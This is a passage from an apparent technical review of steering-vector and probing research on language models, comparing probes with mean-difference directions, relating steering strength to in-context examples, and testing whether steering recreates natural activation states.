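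Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes were closer to the small-λ end than the best steering directions were. When they also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference used as a probe.

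For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference (Δμ). A simple calculation explains much of this shortfall. It assumes that only the part of the push along Δμ affects the answer, so the effect depends on the direction's cosine with Δμ and on how hard one can push before reaching the limit on side effects. For Qwen, the predicted effect was 33% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured effect was 25%. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the texts used for the probe were longer than the steering prompts. When both used the same texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the best probes and the best steering directions remained separate in all six combinations.

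These results suggest converting a probe before steering with it, by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The product is the pattern of activation change that accompanies a change in the probe's reading. In the example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0). For the noise-adjusted probe without the λ term, it gives a multiple of the mean difference. The covariance matrix transforms with the activations, so the conversion gives the same direction in every coordinate system, as Yao and colleagues require, but that direction depends on the dataset. If the probe fails to steer and the mean difference from the same data succeeds, the two can still be the covector and the vector of one representation.

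The conversion doesn't guarantee control, because the mean difference includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Galeone and colleagues attribute the failure of their mean-difference direction to differences in how the prompts were built. Their proposed test also has a weakness. In the example, the vector (1, 0) steers impatience perfectly, but projecting activations onto it measures impatience plus formality, so with enough variation in formality it would look like a poor detector. A steering direction that detects poorly should therefore first get the same noise adjustment as a probe.

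Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. They transferred steering vectors with the map from the first model to the second, and probes with the transpose of the map from the second to the first, because vectors and covectors transform differently. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own, and kept a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance, and some of the loss may come from the maps. Still, finding the same probe in two models is weak evidence that the same steering will work in both.

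### Readability through the output projection

The logit lens may be a better guide than probe accuracy to where steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the lens ranks the correct answer first at each layer, then steered with difference-of-means vectors and measured the change in the target answer's probability. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, even though steering had no effect in the early layers.

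Billa's explanation is that later layers pass the added vector on largely unchanged, so steering works if the unembedding matrix turns that vector into a high score for the target token. This would also explain why the logit lens was better for choosing steering layers than the tuned lens, which is trained to account for what later layers will add. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer chosen with the logit lens gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five kinds of task, compared with one of five for the tuned lens.

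Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read and that don't steer at all. Without those concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stays at 0.84 or more on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. Lens accuracy and steering effects also both increase with depth, but in a separate layer-by-layer analysis, they still had a correlation of 0.51 after controlling for depth.

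There were exceptions. The lens was right on 27% of odd-or-even prompts, but the steering vector ranked "odd" only 13,440th among the tokens it promoted. For gender, the lens was right on 50% of prompts, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa's explanation is that the starting probability was about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. If the probability was near 0.4 on every prompt, this can't be the reason, because adding 1 to the log odds would have raised it to 0.64. The observed gain corresponds to adding only 0.05 to the log odds.

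The main tests used single-token answers, which a vector can affect by changing the output directly. Steering refusal worked well from the middle layer of a small Llama model. High lens accuracy is therefore a good sign for steering, but low accuracy at layer 13 doesn't rule out an impatience vector that acts through later layers. If lens accuracy is high and steering works, the activation-level explanation is probably close to the output-level one, because little computation remains between them.

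### What makes a direction effective

For directions that act through later layers, the Jacobian can replace the unembedding matrix. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability of a set of tokens that express it. For a small push v, they show that the change in this probability is a product:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

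Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. It is low if the push has little effect on later layers. Responsiveness is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. It is low if those tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and that variable, so it is negative if the push raises other tokens' logits more, on average, than those of the concept's tokens.

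In the toy model at h = (1, 2), token A has a probability of 0.47, and adding v changes the logits by (2, 0, −1). If A alone expresses the concept, capacity is 1.08, responsiveness is 0.50 and alignment is 0.98, so their product is 0.53. This predicts that adding a tenth of v will raise A's probability by 0.053, which matches the actual increase. Adding all of v raises it by 0.41 rather than the predicted 0.53, because the prediction is accurate only for small pushes. If A started at a probability of 0.001, responsiveness would be only 0.03, and a small push would change A's probability so little that it would seem to fail however good the direction was.

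Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The models were sensitive to only a few directions at a time, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean-difference directions had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probe directions had 38% more. The best direction for a concept also varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers.

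They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average. These "causal probes" had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Their steering scores, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, were higher than those of ordinary probes by a median of 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma.

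For many concepts, a single direction can both detect the concept and steer the model reasonably well, even though ordinary probe training doesn't find it. When an ordinary probe fails to steer, the model may still use the information the probe detects. But causal probes often steered only about as well as mean differences, so they are more useful for testing whether one direction can do both than for getting the strongest effect.

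### A procedure

The following steps test a probe and a steering vector in both roles.

1. Fill in the earlier checklist for both claims. Read and steer at the same position on the same kind of text.
2. On half of the data, fit a probe and compute the mean difference.
3. On the other half, measure how well each direction separates the two classes.
4. Add each direction at several strengths. Compare the changes in log odds at the same KL divergence on neutral text.
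5. If the probe reads well but doesn't steer, train a causal probe. If the steering vector doesn't read well, adjust it for noise and test it again.

Before the fourth step, it takes little compute to check the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between this ratio and steerability across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. A probe can be accurate even when the ratio is low. In the two-entry example, the probe is perfect however much formality varies, but the ratio is only 0.01 when formality has a standard deviation of 5. Because the study is purely correlational, a low ratio is only a warning, and the steering test is still needed.

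One control for the probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. Another is to test it on examples that look alike and differ only in the property being probed. Galeone and colleagues found that one of their detectors could also separate obscure real entities from common ones, which makes it less likely that the detector merely recognized odd names.

The most important control for steering is a random direction matched for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on trivia questions to which the models gave unstable wrong answers. This raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, but random directions also raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Other useful checks are reversing the vector's sign, trying other layers and confirming that the answer's starting probability isn't close to 0 or 1.

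The results for one direction fall into four cases:

| Reads well | Steers well | Most likely interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One direction can both read and control the behavior | Whether the effect matches the output-level claim |
| Yes | No | The information is present, but this direction doesn't control the behavior | The mean difference, a causal probe and other layers |
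| No | Yes | The direction is noisy to read, or it pushes on the output without tracking the behavior | The noise-adjusted direction and its lens reading |
| No | No | There is no evidence for this direction | Other layers and nonlinear probes |

Suppose the impatience probe predicts impatience well but adding it to the activations doesn't change the behavior, while adding the mean difference from the same prompts raises the log odds of the impatient letter by 2. If the output-level explanation also gives an increase of 2, the probe's failure to steer is no reason to reject a match, because the mean difference gives the right prediction and the probe is still a valid measure of the same property. Showing more than an output match would still require ruling out other vectors with the same effect and checking that the steered activations resemble ones the model produces without steering.

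If steering with neither direction changes the model's choice, at any layer or strength, but the probe still predicts that choice well, the activation-level explanation is more doubtful. The model may represent impatience without using it to choose between the letters. The output-level explanation can still be right, but then the probe is detecting something else that happens on the same prompts.

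A direction may change the model's choice when added but fail to predict that choice, even after the noise adjustment. Its lens reading may then show mainly the letter of the impatient answer, which suggests that the direction directly makes the model more likely to output that letter. Swapping the letters of the two options tests this, because a direction that promotes the letter will then favor the patient answer. If the direction still favors the impatient answer, it may act on a later stage of the decision, and a probe at a later layer might detect what it changes.

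When a direction neither predicts a behavior nor controls it, the model may still represent the concept in a form that no single direction captures. Billa found this in Gemma-2-2B on geography questions. A small nonlinear network recovered every answer at a layer where the logit lens was right only 28% of the time.

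## How to relate steering strength to prompts and output odds

Prompts and steering vectors can push a model toward the same answers. If one explanation of a persona is about a vector and the other is about examples in the prompt, comparing them requires knowing how many examples have the same effect as a given steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues propose a single equation that covers both steering and examples.

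### One equation for examples and steering

In their experiments, the model sees N earlier questions about a trait, each with the persona's answer filled in, before it answers a new one. Bigelow and colleagues treat these examples as evidence for one of two hypotheses: that the conversation calls for the persona, or that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the first hypothesis over the second:

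odds after the examples = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the examples are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Five assumptions lead from there to a formula for the model's answers:

1. The probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona.
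2. Every example that contradicts a hypothesis lowers the log likelihood of that hypothesis by the same amount. All N examples fit the persona, so the log likelihood ratio is proportional to N.
3. Later examples count for less. Earlier work found that a model's predictions improve with the number of examples according to a power law, so the evidence is multiplied by N^(−α), which makes it γN^(1−α).
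4. At the steered layer, the log odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation.
5. The same linear function applies to every input, so adding m times the steering vector changes the log odds by a·m whatever the prompt contains.

Writing b for the log prior odds without steering, the result is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

An intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, so with the usual logistic function, the persona's answer would become less likely as examples accumulate.

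The third assumption doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner who saw independent examples would give them all equal weight, so α would be 0. The power law is a correction that makes the formula fit what language models do.

The fourth assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds are w·h plus a constant, adding m times v to the activation h changes them by m(w·v), so a is w·v. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions and that w points the same way as v, though probes and steering vectors often point in different directions. Neither assumption is needed for the log odds to change linearly with m, which requires only that w·v isn't zero.

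Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because a·m, like b, doesn't depend on the examples. The sum alone doesn't establish this interpretation, since a fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant. But it does rule out that steering changes how much each example counts, because that would change γ, and the effect of steering on the log odds would then grow with the number of examples.

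### A worked example

With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are 2m − 6 + √N. The table lists them for three steering strengths, with the probability of the persona's answer in parentheses.

| Examples | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 (0.002) | −4 (0.02) | −2 (0.12) |
| 4 | −4 (0.02) | −2 (0.12) | 0 (0.50) |
| 16 | −2 (0.12) | 0 (0.50) | 2 (0.88) |
| 36 | 0 (0.50) | 2 (0.88) | 4 (0.98) |
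| 64 | 2 (0.88) | 4 (0.98) | 6 (0.998) |

The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero, which happens at N = (6 − 2m)². Without steering, this crossover takes 36 examples. It takes 16 at a strength of 1, 4 at a strength of 2 and none at a strength of 3. (Beyond 3, the formula no longer applies. It would give 4 examples again at a strength of 4, but the model already favors the persona's answer without any.)

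Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log odds, but the first unit replaces 20 examples and the second replaces 12, so no fixed number of examples matches one unit. Someone who counted only examples could conclude that the vector loses its effect as the strength increases.

For other values of the parameters, the crossover is at

N = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent magnifies errors. If b were −6.6 instead of −6, a 10% difference, the crossover without steering would move from 36 examples to about 44, a 21% increase.

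### How well the equation fits

In their main tests, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning, and steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 12. For each persona, they combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the four parameters to the resulting 725 averages. To test the equation, they repeatedly left out a few neighboring strengths, fitted the parameters to the rest, and predicted the averages they had left out.

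| Model or task | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits with a higher prior | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | not reported |

These are strong results for an equation with four parameters, and they aren't limited to small models, since they also hold for the larger Llama model. But the parameters must be refitted for each model and persona. The value of *a* comes from measuring the effect of steering, so the equation can't predict what a new vector will do. Also, most of the predictions are interpolations, because the strengths between −1 and 1 are only 0.1 apart.

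A correlation between probabilities is a weak test for very likely or very unlikely answers, because a large error in their log odds barely changes the probability. Many of the averages also lie on a plateau near 1, so the fit mainly supports the equation around the crossover. A stricter test would estimate the effect of examples without steering and the effect of steering without examples, then predict the log odds for every combination of the two.

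### Where the equation fails

At large steering strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moves toward 0.5, even after many examples. A theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests why. As the vector added at every token position grows, the original activation becomes negligible after normalization. Later layers also normalize their inputs, so their additions stay bounded. In the limit, the logits depend only on the vector, not on the prompt.

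In the toy model with normalization, adding v = (1, 0) once to h = (1, 2) raises the log odds of A over B from 0 to 1. Adding it ten times raises them only to 2.5, and further additions never raise them above 2.83. A prompt that starts at (−3, 2), with log odds of −3.1, approaches the same limit as v is added repeatedly.

In the persona experiment, a model in this state would answer Yes with the same probability q on every statement. The persona's answer would then have probability q on the half of the statements where that answer is Yes and 1 − q on the other half, which averages to 0.5 whatever q is. An average at chance level therefore doesn't show that the model is undecided about each statement, since it might be answering Yes to all of them.

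Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied the range in between, using the same Gemma and Qwen models and the same layers. They found that the log odds rise linearly at small strengths, then the curve bends and levels off. They explain this by proposing that strong steering moves activations out of the region that later layers learned to process. They model this as a gradual loss of validity, which fits the curves well, but they chose its mathematical form partly for convenience. Their account is compatible with the theorem, which describes the limit but not the strength at which the curve starts to bend.

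As a useful check on the log odds between two answers, Xu and colleagues also propose measuring the answers' total probability, which falls when the model stops giving a valid answer. Suppose that steering changes the probability of Yes from 0.02 to 0.10 and that of No from 0.88 to 0.10. The total falls from 0.90 to 0.20, so the model now writes something else most of the time. With the log odds alone, this would look like a large change in belief, because the log odds of Yes rise from −3.8 to 0.

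The probability of a single token can also mislead at moderate steering strengths. In tests on eleven models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most tokens related to a concept first rises and then falls, because a few other related tokens come to dominate. In their simplified model, the log odds between any two tokens still change linearly with steering strength.

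The assumption that steering has the same effect on every input is more doubtful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests it on averages, which could hide opposite effects on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports such a case in Gemma-3-4B-PT, where a fixed vector built to favor correct answers favored whichever answer, correct or wrong, was already more probable.

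Steering could produce this pattern by multiplying the log odds instead of adding to them. Doubling, for example, turns log odds of 1 into 2 and log odds of −1 into −2. If the correct answer starts ahead on most questions, the average will still look like a steady push toward correctness. Multiplication can't explain the persona results, because there the persona's answer starts unlikely and steering makes it likely. But the finding is a good reason to split the questions by which answer is ahead before steering and fit each group separately.

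The equation also allows only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else. It treats even the sentiment task, which has three labels, as a choice between the usual meanings and the swapped ones. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's beliefs about many concepts at once, found that steering toward sadness also affected the belief in anger. An equation with only two hypotheses can't show this kind of side effect.

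Bigelow and colleagues tested only difference-of-means vectors, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The model might represent the belief nonlinearly, the method might have found a poor vector, or the model might not represent the concept at all. Setting a to 0 makes the equation fit this case, but doesn't explain why steering had no clear effect.

### What an accurate equation would establish

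If the equation were exactly right for every strength and every number of examples, it would predict the effects of both steering and adding examples, and when the two are equivalent. For example, steering at a strength of 1 after 16 examples would give the same odds as 36 examples without steering. That would be an intervention match, the second of the four grades of sameness, for the average probability of the persona's answer. It wouldn't show that the two interventions have the same effect on other tokens or on a longer reply.

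It also would not establish the third grade, a shared variable. Contributions to the final logits add up, so two influences that reach the output separately can also add up in log odds. In one hypothetical model, the steering vector goes straight to the output and adds 2m, while an attention head counts the earlier answers and adds √N. This model satisfies the equation in the worked example exactly, but nothing inside it represents a belief in the persona. A second model, in which both interventions change a single number at layer 12 and later layers turn that number into an answer, would produce the same table.

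An internal intervention could distinguish the two models. After 36 examples, one could reset the number at layer 12 to its value without examples. This would cancel the effect of the examples in the second model, but the first has no such number to reset. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether belief is located in the few layers where steering works, and whether changing specific neurons there would have predictable effects.

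Two findings give reason for caution about a shared variable. Xu and colleagues obtained similar curves from steering vectors, from fine-tuning part of a model's weights, and from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to a weight matrix, so the shape of the curve doesn't identify the mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors after different numbers of examples. Adding a single example caused a sudden drop in cosine similarity to the original vector, and the vectors computed with examples steered less strongly at equal length. If belief had the same direction in every context, we would expect these vectors to be nearly the same. Bigelow and colleagues don't yet have an explanation for the weaker effect.

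### A vector that replaces a prompt token

Another approach compares prompts and steering inside the model. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts with a single attention head. A head computes a query vector for the token it is processing, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can attend to. Tokens whose keys match the query better get more weight, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values.

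A prompt token adds a key and a value to this average. For example, suppose the values are single numbers. The last input token has weight 1 and value 0, the earlier tokens together have weight 4 and value 0, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 1. The head's output is then 3/8, or 0.375.

If we remove the prompt token, we can get the same output by changing the last input token's weight and value. Its weight has to be the sum of the two tokens' weights, 1 + 3 = 4, and its value has to be the weighted average of their values, 0 and 1, which is 0.75. The output is then 4 × 0.75 / 8 = 0.375.

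Steering adds one vector r to the token's activation, which changes the key and the value together. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable r exists if there is a direction z that changes how well the key matches this query but leaves the value alone. Their solution is

r = s·(h_prompt − h_last) + c·z

Here h_prompt and h_last are the activations of the two tokens, and s is the prompt token's share of their combined weight, 0.75 in the example. The first term gives the right value. We then choose c to make the weight right too. In the example, this means raising the token's attention score by ln 4, about 1.39.

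This conversion from a prompt to a steering vector is exact for the query it was built for, but may not be for others. If a later token's query gave the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3, and no other weight changed, the prompted output would fall to 1/6, or about 0.17, while the steered output would stay at 0.375. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. With one prompt token and one steered token, this set is large, because only one or two directions of change in the query can break the match. Longer prompts usually shrink it. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, more prompt tokens or more steered tokens tended to give larger errors.

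A layer also has many heads, which all read the same steered activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has its own matching vector but no single vector works for both. Even a match for a whole layer depends on holding the other activations fixed, but in a real run, steering at one layer changes the queries at later ones. Zhu and Zhu therefore don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely.

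The solution isn't unique either. In the example, we could leave the last input token's weight at 1 and raise its value to 1.875, which gives the same output, 1.875/5 = 0.375. So a vector can reproduce a head's prompted output without changing the key and value the way their formula does.

For OLMo, Zhu and Zhu also fitted a vector to all the heads of a layer at once to match the effect of an instruction as closely as possible. Its cosine similarity to the usual difference-of-means vector was positive at every layer they tested. The two methods therefore partly agree, even though only the fitted vector depends on the particular prompt.

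In their behavioral experiments, steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and it could change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The steering might have changed an internal state that persisted, or it might have changed the first few words of the response, which then influenced the rest as a prompt would. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. In the second case, an activation-level explanation is needed only for the first few words, because the text accounts for what follows.

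### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

Any prompt can be described as a change in activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a response that a model wrote under an instruction, run the model on that response with and without the instruction, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. Adding these differences back reproduces the effect of the instruction by definition. But this gives a separate vector for every token, which hardly explains anything. It reduces to ordinary steering only if all the differences have the same direction and length.

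The second condition clearly fails. When Heyman and Vandeputte told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to be sycophantic, the instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. The changes were larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have continued differently. They therefore trained a replacement that keeps a single direction at each layer but uses each activation to calculate how much of that direction to add.

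Steering this model at one layer with a difference-of-means vector gave an average score of 46 out of 100 across three persona traits. At the same level of coherence, a constant vector trained to imitate the prompted activations scored 79, and a version with a separate strength for each token scored 91. Most of the improvement came from training the vector, and the rest came from letting the strength vary by token.

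A single direction wasn't enough for some instructions about the format of a reply. For these, Heyman and Vandeputte compared two ways of training the same kind of single-layer replacement. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the replacement followed 29% of the instructions when it was trained to reproduce the prompted activations. When it was trained only to make the prompted responses more likely, it followed 63%, compared with 72.5% for the prompt itself. Since it came much closer to the prompt's behavior without being trained to match the activations, a good output match is weak evidence that the internal changes are the same.

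Heyman and Vandeputte measure internal similarity directly by dividing the difference between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's own effect. A score of 0 means that steering imitates the prompt perfectly, and a score of 1 means that it is no better than leaving the model unsteered. They also score reworded prompts that ask for the same trait, to show how much variation to expect between equivalent prompts. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, the replacement that steers at every layer was closer to the original prompt than the reworded prompts were. Vectors added at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 later on, so later layers partly corrected the mismatch.

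Two of the methods that steer at every layer, one with constant strength and one with varying strength, produced activations close to the prompted ones, but their steering vectors at the same layers had low cosine similarity. This is possible because the effects of steering at successive layers accumulate. Suppose one method adds (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 11, and another adds them in the reverse order. If the model passes both vectors on unchanged, each method has added a total of (1, 1) after layer 11, even though the two methods' vectors are perpendicular at both layers.

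A low cosine similarity between two such vectors is therefore poor evidence that they work differently, and neither vector necessarily shows what the prompt does at that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend testing this by replacing the prompt's effect at one layer at a time and leaving the prompt in place everywhere else. For the persona question, comparing the activations after steering with those after 36 examples would also be better, with the differences between several sets of 36 examples as the baseline.

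## How to test whether steering recreates a state the model itself uses

A steering vector can produce the right answer by putting the model into a state that it never reaches on its own. An impatience vector that works this way can make the model choose the ten dollars, but it doesn't explain why the model chooses them without steering. Two studies seem to conflict on whether steering recreates natural states. Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors were dozens of times larger than the natural changes they were supposed to imitate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that steering along natural activations gave natural outputs, and that the activations and outputs had closely matching shapes.

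### Editing a state and checking the next step

Before testing ordinary steering, Shih and colleagues ran the state-tracking experiment described earlier, in which the correct state is always known. The task is a walk through eight states. In one version, the states correspond to quaternions, numbers for which the order of multiplication matters (i times j is k, but j times i is −k). Each state has a symbol (1, i, j or k) and a sign, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. The symbol depends only on which moves have occurred. The sign also depends on their order, so the model has to take that order into account. The other version uses the symmetries of a square.

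A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B writes j as its current state. The researchers take the average layer-12 activation for −j, subtract the average for j, and keep the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. They add this part to the activation at the token that gives the sign, leaving the written j unchanged. They call the edited part of the activation a register, the term for a small storage cell in a processor.

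If the next move is i, the correct next state is k, but a model that computes from the edited value should write −k. The next state followed the edit in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the other version.

An edit that only made a minus sign more likely would also produce −k. The move-swap control tests for this by changing the next move from i to j. The edited state −j then leads to j × (−j) = 1, which has a plus sign, so the same edit has to produce a minus after i and a plus after j. The sign that fit the actual move was more common than the sign that fit the alternative move by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the other.

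The edit might also carry over a finished answer. The prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states, so the activation at a state token could already contain the next sign. In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers took the value from a run that had actually reached −j and where the next move led to a plus sign. They inserted it into a run where the next move should lead to a minus sign. The model wrote the sign required by the current run's move in 80% of cases and the sign from the other run in 20%. In the square version, the figures were 90% and 10%.

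A probe could not have shown any of this. It can read the sign perfectly at the edited token even in the original model and in a copy trained only on final answers, because the sign is written in the token itself. In those two models, the edit affected the next state no more than chance. The full result also held in Mistral-7B, where the next state followed the edit in 93% and 94% of cases.

Shih and colleagues also found where later layers read the value. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next sign, removed 94% of the effect. In the square version, they had to block four connections to remove 69%. The edit needed one dimension in the quaternion version and two in the square version, where the leading direction failed on its own. The largest difference between the two states in the square version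 was therefore not the one the model used.

In these tests, the researchers supplied a correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own trace, the next state followed the edit in 90% of cases in the square version but only 66% in the quaternion version, below the 70% threshold they had set. The final answer usually followed the edit too (85% and 72%), but this adds little evidence because the model can continue from the altered state it has just written.

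### Function vectors and the correspondence hypothesis

Most behaviors have no known update rule, so this full test can't be run on them. Shih and colleagues therefore tested a weaker claim about function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as translating a word.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They run the model on prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as pairs of opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last token. Then they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert one head's average output at a time. The heads that most raise the probability of the correct answer presumably carry information about the task. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs.

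The vector for GPT-J, a 28-layer model, used the ten best heads. Adding it at layer 9 raised accuracy from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers later computation instead of changing the output directly.

A steering vector may or may not recreate the model's own representation of the task. Shih and colleagues' correspondence hypothesis is that steering recreates the activation the model naturally produces at the steered layer when it performs the task. If this is true, moving the natural activation into another run should also produce the behavior, and the steering vector should still work when its length is reduced to that of the natural change.

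They tested both predictions in two settings. Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, with steering at layer 7, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish, with steering at layer 8. Each model had 64 test prompts, each with a correct and a shuffled version. They applied every intervention to the shuffled version and measured how much it raised the log odds of the correct answer over a fixed alternative.

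For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the activations from the correct prompt. This raised the log odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. Because the patch includes the last layer, it copies the correct prompt's prediction for the first answer token. The result is therefore useful for judging the size of other effects, but it isn't evidence about where the model represents the task.

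| Intervention | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change at the function vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change at that length | 61% | 9% |
| Another task's function vector at that length | 67% | −3% |
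| Random direction at that length | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation had almost no effect, and the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, these vectors also had almost no effect.

The scaled-down result adds little to the length ratios, because it is consistent with an effect proportional to the vector's length. Dividing Qwen's 54% by 77 gives 0.7%, which matches the measured value. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.2%, which is higher than the measured 1.7% but within the 95% interval, whose upper end is 3.5%. These results don't suggest a threshold below which the vector stops working, but a useful effect requires a very long vector.

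The last four rows show whether adding any vector of that size would have the same effect. In Llama, only the function vector clearly favored the correct answer. In Qwen, three other directions, including a vector for a different task, worked about as well, although a random direction was weaker. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that the Qwen vector specifically represents the past tense. But each model was tested on only one task, at one layer and one strength, all chosen because steering worked well there, so these results don't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

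### How much the negative result rules out

The choice of layer limits what the failed patch can show. Shih and colleagues intervened at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that make up the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, so the natural activation at the patched layers is computed before those heads run. After the patch, the heads still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The patch could therefore fail even if the function vector were a perfect copy of what the heads normally output.

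This could also explain why the natural change is so small. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words, and by layer 7 or 8 the last token's activation may contain little information that distinguishes them, which would partly account for the ratio of 77. The method also contributes to the ratio, since Todd and colleagues summed ten or more heads and added the result, while Shih and colleagues used three heads in Qwen and one in Llama and multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10.

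The token position is probably less of a problem. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors mostly come from key colon tokens, such as the last colon in a prompt with examples, and the prompts in this test also end in a colon ("A:"). A fairer test would repeat the natural patch at the same position, but at a layer just after the heads that carry the task.

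Todd and colleagues tried something similar in GPT-J by adding the average activation from correct prompts at a single layer, which raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39% to 80%. But they added a whole activation to the existing one instead of replacing it, so this doesn't recreate a natural state either.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again later. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a separate representation of the task, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This counts against an early conversion and is consistent with the vector staying in the residual stream until later layers read it, but the output of the original heads might behave the same way.

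They also assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. A vector that favored the correct answer should have favored the other label after the swap. Based on the averages they report for Qwen, steering lowered the log odds of label 0 over label 1 by about 1.4 when label 0 was correct and by 0.8 when label 1 was correct. So steering pushed Qwen toward label 1 in both cases, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time.

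Together, these results refute the correspondence hypothesis for the two layers tested. They don't show whether the model has a natural task state a few layers later, or whether a function vector acts as a crude substitute for it.

### When an unnatural activation matters

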